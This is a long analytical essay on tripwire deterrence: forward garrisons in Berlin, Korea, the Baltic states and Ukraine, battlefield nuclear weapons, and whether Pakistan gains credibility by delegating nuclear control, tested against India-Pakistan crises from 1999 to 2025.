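A tripwire force is a garrison that is too small to win but stands where an attacker must fight it and so risk a wider war. Schelling's example was West Berlin, more than 150 kilometres inside East Germany, where some 12,000 American, British and French soldiers faced the Red Army. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) quotes his account of what these soldiers could do: "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would leave the United States no graceful way to give up the city, and that the Soviets held back because they knew this. A treaty leaves a government more room to back out. The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide how much help to give, and a government that wants to stay out of a war can usually find wording that allows it.

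The argument depends on the attacker being unable to get what it wants without killing the soldiers, and on their deaths bringing their government into the war. If both were certain, the garrison would work like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in the game of Chicken, and only how far the war would spread would be left to chance. In practice the attacker may find a way around the soldiers, or their government may decide not to respond, so the garrison creates a risk that the government will enter the war, not a certainty.

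Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of killing the soldiers, their deaths have a 40% chance of bringing the United States into the war, and that war has a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear disaster. The conditional risk, *q*, is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 3.6%, well above the 1% threshold in the earlier illustration. If the attacker finds a plan that kills the soldiers only one time in five, *q* falls to 0.8% and the garrison no longer deters. (This leaves out any war the United States would have joined anyway, for which the garrison deserves no credit.)

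### Going round the soldiers

In June 1948 Stalin closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without attacking the garrison, so the West had to choose between supplying the city by air and shooting its way through. The airlift worked, and he ended the blockade in May 1949. The garrison may have made it harder for the West to leave, but it did not prevent the blockade.

An attacker can also capture soldiers and so restrain the side that sent them. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces seized several hundred United Nations peacekeepers after NATO air strikes, and NATO stopped the strikes.

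Whether a force is a tripwire therefore depends on the danger it is in. Mastro makes this point in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia* against researchers who classify forces by size. A few dozen soldiers on a disputed bridge might be more of a tripwire than a thousand in barracks far from anything the attacker wants. The main base of the British-led force in Estonia is at Tapa, more than 100 kilometres west of the border town of Narva, so Russian troops could occupy Narva without meeting that force.

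### Would their deaths bring a war?

Reiter and Poast doubt that deaths in a forward garrison would force a government to fight, because governments have often not escalated after similar losses. The United States withdrew its troops after the 1983 bombing of its barracks in Beirut and the 1993 battle in Mogadishu, without a public backlash. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%.

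These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The Americans in Beirut and Mogadishu were on peacekeeping missions, and no treaty ally's survival was at stake. About five weeks after the second destroyer attack, Japan killed some 2,400 Americans at Pearl Harbor, and Congress declared war the next day. Large losses in a plain act of aggression can evidently lead the United States to declare war even when scattered losses at sea did not, and an invasion of a NATO country would look more like Pearl Harbor.

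Survey experiments allow a more controlled test. Musgrave and Ward (2023), in *The Tripwire Effect*, used two kinds on Americans. In a vignette experiment, randomly chosen groups read short accounts of a crisis that differ in one detail. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once to estimate how much each one matters. Musgrave and Ward concluded that the tripwire effect is at best far weaker than analysts and policymakers commonly assume. Their earlier working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), reports that hypothetical attacks on troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly. The pattern fitted a wish for revenge better than a concern for reputation, although Schelling's account relies on both.

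*How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), an article excerpted on the website Hot Air, gives some idea of the size of the effects, though it concerns the presence of troops and not their deaths. Americans were about 3 percentage points more likely to support defending a country if they read that American troops were based there, whether a few thousand or tens of thousands. An alliance treaty added about 5 points. Support was about 15 points lower when respondents read that the operation would probably fail than when they read that it would almost certainly succeed.

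Survey results are mixed. Reiter and Poast describe a survey by Michael Tomz in which respondents disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. A British survey found much the same after the deaths of four pilots. Surveys may also understate the effect of real deaths, because respondents have not watched the funerals on television.

Whether public anger leads to war also depends on the leader. Reiter and Poast cite Rachel Stein's finding that a vengeful public seldom forces a reluctant leader into war, though a leader who wants one can draw on the desire for revenge. The deaths of a garrison would then allow the president to fight without forcing him to. This is a weaker commitment than Schelling described, although it could still frighten an attacker who did not know whether the president would fight. *Conventional Tripwire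 Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends the stronger claim. It predicts that even a small force leaves its government little choice but to fight, because of nationalism, which the dissertation treats as universal.

American presidents seem to have wanted to stay free to decide whether to go to war. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, officials recognised that soldiers' deaths might drag the country into an unwanted war and took steps to make such deaths less likely.

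### Winning before help arrives

Reiter and Poast also argue that a tripwire can fail even when the attacker expects it to work. If the attacker can seize the territory and dig in before reinforcements arrive, the defender must choose between accepting the loss and starting a much harder war. Strategists call this a fait accompli. Reiter and Poast looked for its influence in three cases for which leaders' papers survive.

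In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were as many as 20,000, and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion, telling Kim that the war had to be quick so that the Americans would "not have time to come to their senses".

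Some historians think a January 1950 speech by the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, convinced Stalin that the United States would not fight, because it appeared to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Reiter and Poast reply that Stalin kept worrying about intervention for months afterwards, and that Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a smokescreen. Reiter and Poast are right not to claim that the troop reduction alone caused the invasion, since the Soviet Union had also tested its first nuclear weapon and the Communists had won in China between Stalin's two answers.

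The United States intervened in South Korea within days of the invasion, although it had kept only a few hundred soldiers there. The tripwire failed to deter because Stalin and Kim expected to win before the United States could intervene, and more promises would probably not have changed that.

In their counterfactual study of Belgium in 1914, Reiter and Poast conclude that a small British garrison would have changed nothing, while one large enough to delay the German advance might have prevented the war. Germany's plan for defeating France depended on crossing Belgium fast. Its generals expected Britain to join the war but thought its army would arrive too late to matter. The Belgian chief of staff thought holding the fortress city of Liège would take 60,000 men, and there were 25,000 when the Germans came. But Reiter and Poast's conclusion about the small garrison gives priority to the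 generals' views. Germany's civilian leaders cared a good deal about British neutrality, and the Kaiser briefly tried to call off the attack in the west on 1 August when he thought he had obtained it. A few thousand British soldiers in Liège might have mattered more to him than to his general staff.

For Berlin, Reiter and Poast rely on Soviet and East German archives, which contain no plan to invade the western half of the city, or even a discussion of it as a contingency. They conclude that the garrison deterred nothing because nobody intended to attack. That inference is not quite safe, because a threat that worked perfectly might keep an option from ever coming up in a meeting, and the same records show that officials worried about how the West would react to closing the border. Still, the best-known success of the tripwire is not evidence that tripwires work, since a Soviet government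 with no interest in storming the city would have left the same record.

None of these cases is a strong test of Schelling's mechanism. In 1950 the Soviet Union had only just acquired the bomb, and in 1914 no one had it. A quick conquest defeats the threat of reinforcements because they arrive after the fighting is over. It does less to counter the threat of a nuclear accident, because conquering a nuclear power's garrison starts a confrontation that may stay dangerous for months. How much that danger would deter then depends, as in Powell's objection, on whether anyone would choose to escalate over territory already lost.

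### What reassures an ally

Allies also have to believe in American protection. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg argued that token forces might not reassure governments that doubted both America's will to fight and its ability to win. Allies might fear that Washington would withdraw a small force in a crisis. Former Baltic officials told the two researchers that American "skin in the game" raised their confidence, but they also wanted weapons able to counter Russian airpower.

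In their 2022 article *Trivial Tripwires?*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg tested this mainly by surveying defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. They compared tripwires with three alternatives: fighting forces such as a permanent base, brief demonstrations such as exercises, and forces kept offshore. The four options differ in how much resolve they convey and how much they could do in a war. The experts felt safest with fighting forces, which offer both resolve and military capability.

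Mastro doubts that the finding applies to Asia, where, she argues, a brief operation near Chinese forces may be risky enough to show considerable resolve. She adds that nobody can judge how capable a deployment is without looking at the enemy it faces. Even in Europe, the surveys are limited because they measure what allies feel, and a garrison can reassure an ally without frightening its enemy. But if allies and attackers both care most about who would win the first week of fighting, the experts' answers agree with the Korean evidence.

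### The Baltic states and Ukraine

In 2016 NATO agreed to place four battle groups of about 1,200 troops each in Poland and the Baltic states. In a RAND war game the same year, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in about 60 hours. A battalion that can hold out for only that long is effectively a tripwire, and several analysts described the battle groups that way.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO has been moving towards forces that could hold ground. Canada leads a brigade in Latvia, and Germany is building up one in Lithuania that it plans to bring to about 5,000 people by the end of 2027. Russian forces attempting a quick conquest of Lithuania would now have to get through German armour as well as the local army. The Alphen Group's *War and Peace* (2026) criticises a scenario from Harvard's Belfer Center, set around the Suwałki area on the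 Polish-Lithuanian border, for ignoring what Poland and Lithuania would do. Lithuania has about 17,000 regular soldiers and could mobilise 58,000, and the area is hilly, full of ponds and served by only two highways. Russia would not have achieved a fait accompli if local forces were still fighting.

The American part of the commitment has become harder to judge. New Eastern Europe (2025) recalled the 60-hour game and suggested that the question had shifted from whether NATO was ready to fight to whether it would fight. Hooker (2026), in *Putin's next move*, tells European governments to prepare with less American support. Mamedov (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, argues that confrontation in the Baltic distracts the United States from its higher priorities. This is not policy, but a Russian planner estimating the chance that Washington would respond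 to deaths in Lithuania would have reason to read it. The soldiers most likely to die there are now German, and Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own.

Hooker thinks Russia's most likely move is to occupy Svalbard, the Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, because it carries the least risk. A 1920 treaty forbids fortifications there, and there is no garrison that Russia would have to kill. Putting troops on one stretch of a border seems to make unguarded places more attractive targets. Researchers who compare one garrison with another are likely to miss this drawback.

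The same questions apply to the force that Britain and France have proposed for Ukraine. In January 2026 the two governments signed a declaration of intent with Kyiv to send troops once a ceasefire is in place. They have spoken of military hubs and of helping to rebuild the Ukrainian army, not of holding the front line. Troops well behind the line would be safer, but Russia could resume its offensive without touching them. Troops on the line would be a tripwire, but a stray drone or a local commander's mistake could then kill British soldiers during a ceasefire that Moscow was trying to keep. In the terms used earlier, moving troops forward raises both *q* and the background risk, *p*. Russia has said it would treat foreign troops as legitimate targets, which also tests whether Britain and France will send them.

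The Ukrainian army has hundreds of thousands of soldiers and the European force would be far smaller, so the force would contribute to the balance of power mostly through training, air defence and supplies. Any further deterrent effect would depend on Russia believing that two nuclear powers would go to war over their own casualties. Both have avoided a direct war with Russia over Ukraine for more than four years.

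### Weapons that officers might lose

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are usually short-range and meant for use on or near a battlefield, add a different danger. The United States began sending them to Europe in the mid-1950s and had about 7,000 there by the late 1960s, including artillery shells, short-range rockets, bombs and nuclear landmines. Many could reach only a few dozen kilometres, so they had to be close to the fighting.

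An advancing army would threaten to capture or destroy battlefield nuclear weapons. A commander who expects to lose his nuclear shells has a reason to ask for permission to fire them first, and his superiors have less time to decide. Reiter and Poast mention this "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure as part of the case that strategists once made for sending such weapons to Europe. It gives an attacker a reason to fear that a successful advance will lead to nuclear use.

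In a crisis, NATO would also have had to move the weapons from guarded depots to units in the field, where a surprise attack could not destroy them together but many more people would have control of them. If 100 batteries each had a 0.5% chance of firing without orders during a week of heavy fighting, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If one such incident in ten led to general nuclear war, *q* would be about 4%. Coded locks that cut each battery's chance to a tenth would bring *q* down to about 0.5%, below the threshold in the earlier illustration. Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile raises the same dispersal problem.

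Confusion in battle could also create the risk. Many NATO and Soviet aircraft, guns and missile launchers could deliver either nuclear or conventional weapons. An air force that bombed the other side's launchers to slow a conventional offensive would also have destroyed part of its nuclear force, and the losing side might have taken this for the start of a nuclear attack. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen studied this danger, which he called inadvertent escalation because the acts that widen the conflict are not intended to do so. It can happen even when everyone follows orders, and the leader who finally escalates may believe that he is responding to an attack.

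Battlefield nuclear weapons come closer to Schelling's threat than the garrison does, because the risk grows with the fighting and nobody sets its size. Most of that risk arises only if there is an attack, though weapons in peacetime depots add something to *p* through accident and theft.

But the danger may not make the other side more cautious. The Czechoslovak army's war plan of 1964, which historians published after the Cold War, assumed that NATO would use nuclear weapons and called for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to fire large numbers of its own at the outset. The planners evidently believed NATO's nuclear threat, and they responded by planning to hit NATO's weapons early, which would have left less time for anyone to stop.

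### Carte Blanche

In June 1955 NATO air forces held an exercise called Carte Blanche to practise this kind of war. Over a few days they simulated 335 nuclear explosions, 268 of them on West German territory. The German press reported an estimate of 1.7 million Germans dead and 3.5 million wounded, not counting deaths from fallout. West Germany had joined NATO the month before, and the Social Democratic opposition used the figures to attack the government's rearmament plans.

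By these numbers, the defended country would have suffered a disaster even if the war had stopped well short of an exchange between Washington and Moscow, whereas the earlier arithmetic assumed equal harm to the two sides and none to anyone else. Its government would have had strong reason to plead with the Americans not to fire, and a Soviet leader could have counted on that. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) notes that West Germany could not accept complete dependence on the United States, especially as any escalation would certainly destroy German territory. Nuclear sharing, under which allied crews train to deliver American bombs, was partly a response to such worries.

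Even after Carte Blanche, West German governments mostly continued to prefer an early nuclear threat to plans for a long conventional defence, which would also have wrecked their country and might have frightened Moscow less. The exercise showed how horrifying the weapons would be to use, which was close to being the argument for having them.

### Does a small nuclear strike stop a war or spread it?

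Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, thought a small nuclear strike might stop a Soviet attack. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1966), he objected to the Kennedy administration's wish to fight such an attack with conventional forces for as long as possible. He doubted that the Soviets would deliberately attack Western Europe if they expected a nuclear response, so he thought a serious attack would probably start with a misjudgment of Western resolve. In his view, a few nuclear explosions would correct that misjudgment, and Soviet leaders who feared general war as much as anyone would then have more reason to halt than to fire back. A large conventional build-up might instead persuade them that they could fight in Europe without having to reckon with nuclear weapons.

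The opposing view holds that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons is the best stopping place. Schelling argued in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* that both sides recognise this line without negotiating it, much as armies have sometimes kept to "no gas" when they could not have agreed on "some gas". Both can see whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon, but they would find it much harder to agree, during a war and without talking, that twelve is acceptable and thirteen is not. Nitze had the same worry about Schelling's Berlin paper.

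No nuclear-armed state has ever used a nuclear weapon against another, so the evidence comes from war games. In Proud Prophet, a large American game in 1983, players tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet side to back down. The Soviet side took them as an attack and responded with nuclear strikes of its own, and the game ended in a general nuclear exchange. Players may be readier to escalate than real leaders because they have no cities to lose. But games also leave out frightened subordinates and failed communications, which may make a real war harder to control.

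The few explosions Brodie had in mind, like the demonstration strike that Schelling considered over Berlin, would have needed tight control, whereas battlefield weapons were dangerous because control over them could be lost. NATO planned on 268 explosions in West Germany, so it had clearly not organised itself for the few that Brodie had in mind.

### Weapons on an ally's soil

If battlefield nuclear weapons deter attackers, countries that host them should suffer fewer attacks. In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) identified all 23 publicly known cases between 1945 and 2000 in which a state stationed nuclear weapons in another country, and compared how often host countries and other countries were attacked. The difference was statistically negligible. Having a nuclear-armed ally, however, was one of the best protections against attack,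 far better than having an ally without nuclear weapons.

There were only 23 deployments and few attacks on any country, so Fuhrmann and Sechser could easily have missed a modest effect. Governments may also have sent weapons to the allies in most danger, which would make the weapons look less useful than they were. Their result is still consistent with the idea that attackers are deterred once the risk of war passes a threshold. If an American guarantee already put that risk above what an attacker would accept, adding weapons to the country could raise *q* without changing any decision, while the host and its protector carried the extra background risk.

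The United States may have had other reasons for sending nuclear weapons abroad. In a dissertation on American nuclear deployments, Sorg found that the pattern fitted a wish to reassure allies and project power, but did not support extended deterrence, the use of nuclear threats to protect allies, as an explanation. Like the surveys of Baltic experts, this finding concerns the people under American nuclear protection more than the people outside it.

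Russia has since copied the arrangement. President Vladimir Putin announced in March 2023 that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived. Alexander Lukashenko, the Belarusian leader, later said there were several dozen. In December 2025 he announced that Russia's Oreshnik, a missile with a much longer range, had arrived too. Satellite pictures show a rebuilt depot near the town of Asipovichy that looks suitable for warheads, but they don't prove that any are inside.

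The deployment gives Russia little new reach, because Russia already had nuclear-capable missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. Judging by Fuhrmann and Sechser's evidence, the doctrine Putin approved in November 2024 was the more important step. It allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty of Belarus.

The weapons could matter more once a war had begun. If Russia attacked Lithuania partly from Belarus, NATO would want to destroy the Iskander launchers there, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and Moscow would have to decide how to interpret the strikes. NATO planners who take this seriously have a reason to hold back, which benefits Russia whether or not it intended that effect. Putin says Russia keeps control of the warheads, as the United States does with its bombs in Europe, while Lukashenko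 has claimed a say in their use. If his claim were true, he could refuse to fire them but could not fire them alone, so it adds less to the danger than people in Vilnius may think.

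## Does Pakistan gain credibility by loosening nuclear control?

Like NATO in the 1950s, Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to make up for its main adversary's much larger army, in this case India's. Some analysts think that in a war Pakistan's leaders would give up central control of some of those weapons, so an Indian attack would risk a nuclear explosion that nobody in Islamabad had ordered. Pakistani officials deny this. The two countries have gone through six military crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which gives more evidence than most of Schelling's examples do.

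### Three nuclear postures

The political scientist Vipin Narang sorts the smaller nuclear powers by how they plan to use their weapons. A state with a catalytic posture uses them to get a powerful friend to intervene. South Africa, which had six bombs, planned to reveal them to Western governments or test one if it was losing a war, in the hope that Washington would step in. According to MIT News, Narang puts Pakistan in the late 1980s in this group. A state with an assured retaliation posture threatens a nuclear response only to a nuclear attack, as China does and India has mostly done. A state with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons early against a conventional attack. Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace*, dates Pakistan's move to this posture to 1998.

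Pakistan can't count on holding off India in a conventional war. Lahore, its second-largest city, is about 25 kilometres from the Indian border, so a successful offensive could do enormous damage within days. Pakistan therefore threatens early first use of nuclear weapons against invading troops, probably on its own territory, while keeping longer-range missiles in reserve to deter India from responding in kind.

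Pakistan's threat to destroy an armoured column in the desert is somewhat easier to believe than a threat to destroy Delhi, because carrying it out would be less obviously suicidal. But India promised in its 2003 doctrine to retaliate massively for a nuclear attack on its forces anywhere. A Pakistani leader who ordered even a small strike would be risking his own cities, so India could hope that he would hold back.

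### When does control pass to the field?

Early use also puts demands on the command system. Under assertive control, nobody can fire a weapon until the central leadership enables it, so the weapons are useless if the enemy cuts communications first. Under delegative control, the people holding the weapons can fire them even if the leadership is dead or out of reach. NATO faced this tradeoff, known as the always/never problem. Narang also distinguishes ability from authority, since a crew may be physically able to fire but not authorized to.

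A state that plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation can wait until it has been attacked to ready them. China, for example, has kept its warheads apart from its missiles and has practised putting them together as if it had already suffered a nuclear attack. Pakistan, however, might have to fire short-range missiles near the front while India was bombing its headquarters and jamming its radios.

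In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), Narang (2019) calls his earlier division of states into assertive and delegative types too rigid. He argues that every state eventually gives the people holding its weapons the ability to fire them, and that states differ in when they do it. He thinks Pakistan keeps tight control in peacetime but would probably loosen it early in a crisis, perhaps as soon as it saw the Indian army mobilising. It would then assemble its battlefield weapons and prepare to move them forward, with few physical barriers to stop their crews from firing.

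This looks like what Schelling's theory recommends. The background risk, *p*, stays low because the weapons are in storage, and the conditional risk, *q*, rises when India threatens to attack. It would also reduce India's incentive to attack Pakistan's communications. If the weapons need a central order, cutting the links might disable them. Lieutenant General B. S. Nagal, a retired commander of India's nuclear forces, has suggested that India would try this. If the crews can fire alone, the weapons would still work after the links were cut, and frightened officers would decide whether to use them.

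Narang warns that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the Indian advance threatened the country's survival. Suppose India has cut off ten batteries, and each commander independently has a 10% chance of firing at an advance that the leadership would have let pass. The chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the country's red line is in effect that of the most nervous commander.

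Timing is also a problem. If Pakistan disperses its weapons when India mobilises, the danger begins before any attack and lasts as long as the mobilisation. Indian troops stood at the border for about ten months in 2001–02. If dispersed weapons had carried a 0.1% risk of unauthorised use each week, the total risk would have been about 4%, even though India never invaded. That risk gives India a reason to send its troops home, but it does less to deter an attack because India already faces it.

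Other people could also start this process. Narang pointed out in *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, a 2010 Belfer Center policy brief, that a terrorist group could attack India to provoke a crisis and then try to steal a weapon while Pakistan was moving it.

### What Pakistan says and what outsiders infer

Some of Pakistan's nuclear command system is public. In 2000 Pakistan set up its National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear policy and use. The prime minister now chairs it, and the Strategic Plans Division runs the arsenal from day to day. Pakistan says it stores its weapons unassembled in peacetime. Officials have also said the weapons have coded locks and that launching one takes at least two people acting together, though outsiders cannot check either claim.

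In April 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that it says can carry a nuclear warhead. The missile was a response to Cold Start, an Indian plan for quick, limited offensives that would end before other countries could intervene or Pakistan felt desperate enough to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan calls its wider policy full spectrum deterrence, which means having a nuclear option for every level of conflict. *Nuclear Emulation* (Tasleem and Dalton, 2019) describes a view among the policy's supporters that weapons like the Nasr only keep Pakistan's deterrent credible as India improves its forces and aren't a new strategy.

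The claim that authority, or at least the ability to fire, would pass to field commanders is an inference. In the 2010 brief, Narang stated as fact that Pakistan hands nuclear weapons down to the officers who would use them. He was more careful about locks, judging that the weapons probably had none, or had locks that were easy to bypass, because Pakistan's communications may be too unreliable for anything stricter. By 2019 he presented early delegation as a hypothesis. He also admitted that researchers, himself included, often infer a state's command system from its strategy.

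If analysts conclude that Pakistan must delegate because its threat would otherwise not be credible, they have assumed that delegation creates credibility. Their conclusion therefore can't be evidence that loose control works.

Some independent support comes from Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the Strategic Plans Division. He has suggested that Pakistan must design at least the Nasr force so that it could still fire if communications failed. But Prime Minister Shahid Khaqan Abbasi said in New York in 2017 that Pakistan had no tactical nuclear weapons in the field and that the same authority controlled its short-range weapons and all its others.

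Pakistani officials have an obvious motive to deny delegating launch authority, since foreign governments worry about theft. Such denials can also be false, as when Lyndon Johnson publicly denied a delegation he had renewed. But Pakistan's denials deserve some weight. Its army guards its hierarchy closely, and its generals have little reason to want a brigadier deciding whether the country survives. They could have frightened India by hinting at loose control, but they have mostly done the opposite. If India believes the denials, Pakistan gets no leverage from the chance of an unauthorised launch, even if that chance is real.

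### Three crises before Nasr

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them with infantry, artillery and aircraft but ordered its forces not to cross the line. Narang thinks India held back partly because it feared nuclear escalation. India also had reason to stay on its own side because its restraint won it American support while it was gradually winning the battle.

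If Pakistan's weapons were ever under loose control, it was probably during this war. Narang suggests that Pakistan may briefly have delegated control of them because it had no dedicated command system. Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Clinton, later wrote that American intelligence saw signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal, and that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif denied having ordered it. General Pervez Musharraf, who then led the army, wrote that the weapons were not yet operational. Sharif had weak control over his generals, and according to Pauly and McDermott, it is still debated how much he knew beforehand about the invasion plan. He agreed in Washington on 4 July to withdraw, so the nuclear danger, whatever its extent, did not let Pakistan keep the territory it had taken.

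In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. It planned a commando operation across the Line of Control for January, but called it off. In May 2002 attackers killed 31 people at Kaluchak, many of them relatives of Indian soldiers, and war again seemed close. India began withdrawing its troops in October without having attacked.

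Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, give several reasons for India's restraint. Pakistan's peacetime bases were closer to the border, so its army was ready before India's. The United States needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan and pressed India hard not to attack. Pakistan also cracked down on some militant groups, which gave India something to show for the mobilisation. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022 and has an interest in presenting the country's behaviour as responsible, but these facts are on record.

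Pakistan did not make early nuclear use sound likely during this crisis. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, told visiting Italian scientists in January 2002 that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's ruler, repeatedly called nuclear weapons a last resort. In late May, though, Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles in four days, and there were unconfirmed reports of missiles being moved.

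India's restraint after the Mumbai attacks is the strongest case for Pakistan's posture. In November 2008 ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed more than 160 people in the city. India put its air force on alert but didn't mobilise its army, and it told the Americans it was not planning military action. General Shankar Roychowdhury, a former Indian army chief, said that the Pakistani nuclear threat had kept India from seriously considering a conventional strike. The journalist Pranab Samanta wrote that India feared a disproportionate response from Pakistan's unpredictable decision-makers.

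Both men described a decision that Pakistan's leaders might make. Neither mentioned a local commander acting alone, which Narang calls the "mad-man" mechanism and counts as half of the posture's deterrent effect. India may also have had enough other reasons for restraint. Shivshankar Menon, its foreign secretary at the time, later argued that India had more to gain by not attacking, because the world's attention would stay on the terrorists.

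One incident in the crisis did come close to the kind of chance Schelling described. During the Mumbai attacks, a prisoner in Pakistan telephoned President Asif Ali Zardari, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Zardari believed him, and the armed forces began preparing for an attack. It took hours and the help of the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, to establish that the call was a hoax.

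### Three crises after Nasr

Militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, in Kashmir, in September 2016. India announced that its special forces had struck targets across the Line of Control, and said it did not plan to go further. Pakistan denied the raid, which saved it from having to retaliate, and took foreign diplomats to the area to show that nothing had happened. Both armies had made small raids across the line before, but this time India announced one, which suggests it thought the nuclear danger from a raid of this size was small.

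In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. India bombed what it called a militant training camp at Balakot, the first time since 1971 that its aircraft had attacked Pakistan outside the disputed territory of Kashmir. Pakistani aircraft retaliated the next day and, according to Yusuf and Zeb, deliberately dropped their weapons about 500 yards from Indian military targets. Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. The same morning, an Indian air-defence crew mistakenly shot down an Indian helicopter, killing seven people.

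India then reportedly prepared to fire missiles at Pakistan but didn't, and Pakistan released the pilot two days later. Each government credited its own threat with ending the crisis. Pakistan had assembled its National Command Authority, and its military spokesman said he hoped people knew what that meant. But the response Pakistan had prepared was conventional, and Washington was pressing both sides to stop. India also had an election coming, which gave it reasons both to strike and to avoid a long war.

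After gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in April 2025, India went much further. On 7 May it fired missiles at targets in Pakistani Kashmir and in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over the next few days it attacked air bases deep inside the country, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft and attacked Indian bases on 10 May, and the fighting stopped that day after American mediation. India sent no ground troops. Sharif's younger brother Shehbaz, now prime minister, called a meeting of the National Command Authority and then cancelled it.

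Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan took the first steps towards using nuclear weapons in any of the five crises since 2001. They think the missile tests and meetings were meant largely to alarm Washington into restraining India. If they are right, Pakistan's supposed delegation has never been tested, and India's restraint in these crises can't have been a response to dispersed weapons. India could still have held back for fear that Pakistan would disperse them after an invasion.

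Nasr does not seem to have made India more careful about limited attacks. In the crises before 2011, India did not openly attack across the line, even at Kargil. After 2011, it openly attacked across the line or the border three times, with more force each time. Nasr probably didn't cause this. India elected a more hawkish government under Narendra Modi in 2014 and acquired better long-range weapons, and the United States became more tolerant of Indian strikes. Pakistan's supporters can also point out that India has not tried the armoured invasion Nasr is meant to stop, but India had not tried one between 1998 and 2011 either.

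Nuclear weapons probably help explain why none of these crises became a full-scale war. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a companion paper on India's approach, also says they have played a role. It is much harder to show that loose control contributed. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) notes that India and Pakistan face far more international pressure than the superpowers did during the Cold War, and American diplomacy did help end most of the crises.

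Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter*, argues more broadly that postures differ in how well they deter, and finds that asymmetric escalation does best against conventional attacks. Reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2015) questioned his statistics. Among the regional powers in his study, only France and Pakistan had adopted that posture, so the finding depends heavily on the crises described here. Pakistan also changed its posture in the same year as the nuclear tests, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

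### New commands since August 2025

Pakistan first responded to the 2025 fighting by improving its conventional forces. In August it announced an Army Rocket Force Command, which will operate conventional missiles able to strike far behind the front, according to Dawn's *New ‘rocket force’ to bolster strike capability* (2025). The Strategic Plans Division keeps the nuclear missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan’s Army Rocket Force* (2025). With more conventional options, Pakistan would have less need to use nuclear weapons early. However, weapons that make a limited war easier to control also make it more tempting to start, according to an article in War on the Rocks. India might also be unable to tell in time whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

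The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the constitution, passed in November 2025, made the army chief, Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces as well. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee the nuclear forces. General Aamer Raza is the first to hold the post, and The Express Tribune's *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC* (2026) reported his appointment in July. According to The Quint, the prime minister chooses this commander from the army's generals on Munir's recommendation, and the National Command Authority keeps the final say over nuclear use. The government is still working on amendments to the 2010 law that governs the authority.

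Commentators disagree about how much this changes. According to an Asia Times article, control will remain "assertive" and "centralized". The Indian outlet StratNews Global repeats unsourced talk that the civilian-led authority will only receive information. The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, reports that the new commander answers through the army's chain of command.

On any of these accounts, power has moved towards the top of the army, which tightens peacetime control. None of them covers what would happen to a Nasr battery that lost contact with headquarters. This concentration of power might even strengthen the case for delegating in a war, since India could make the weapons useless by killing or isolating fewer people.

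### The missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace before crashing near the town of Mian Channu, according to CASS, a Pakistani research institute. Nobody died. Pakistani officials said the missile was unarmed, and Pakistan didn't fire back, as the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* reported.

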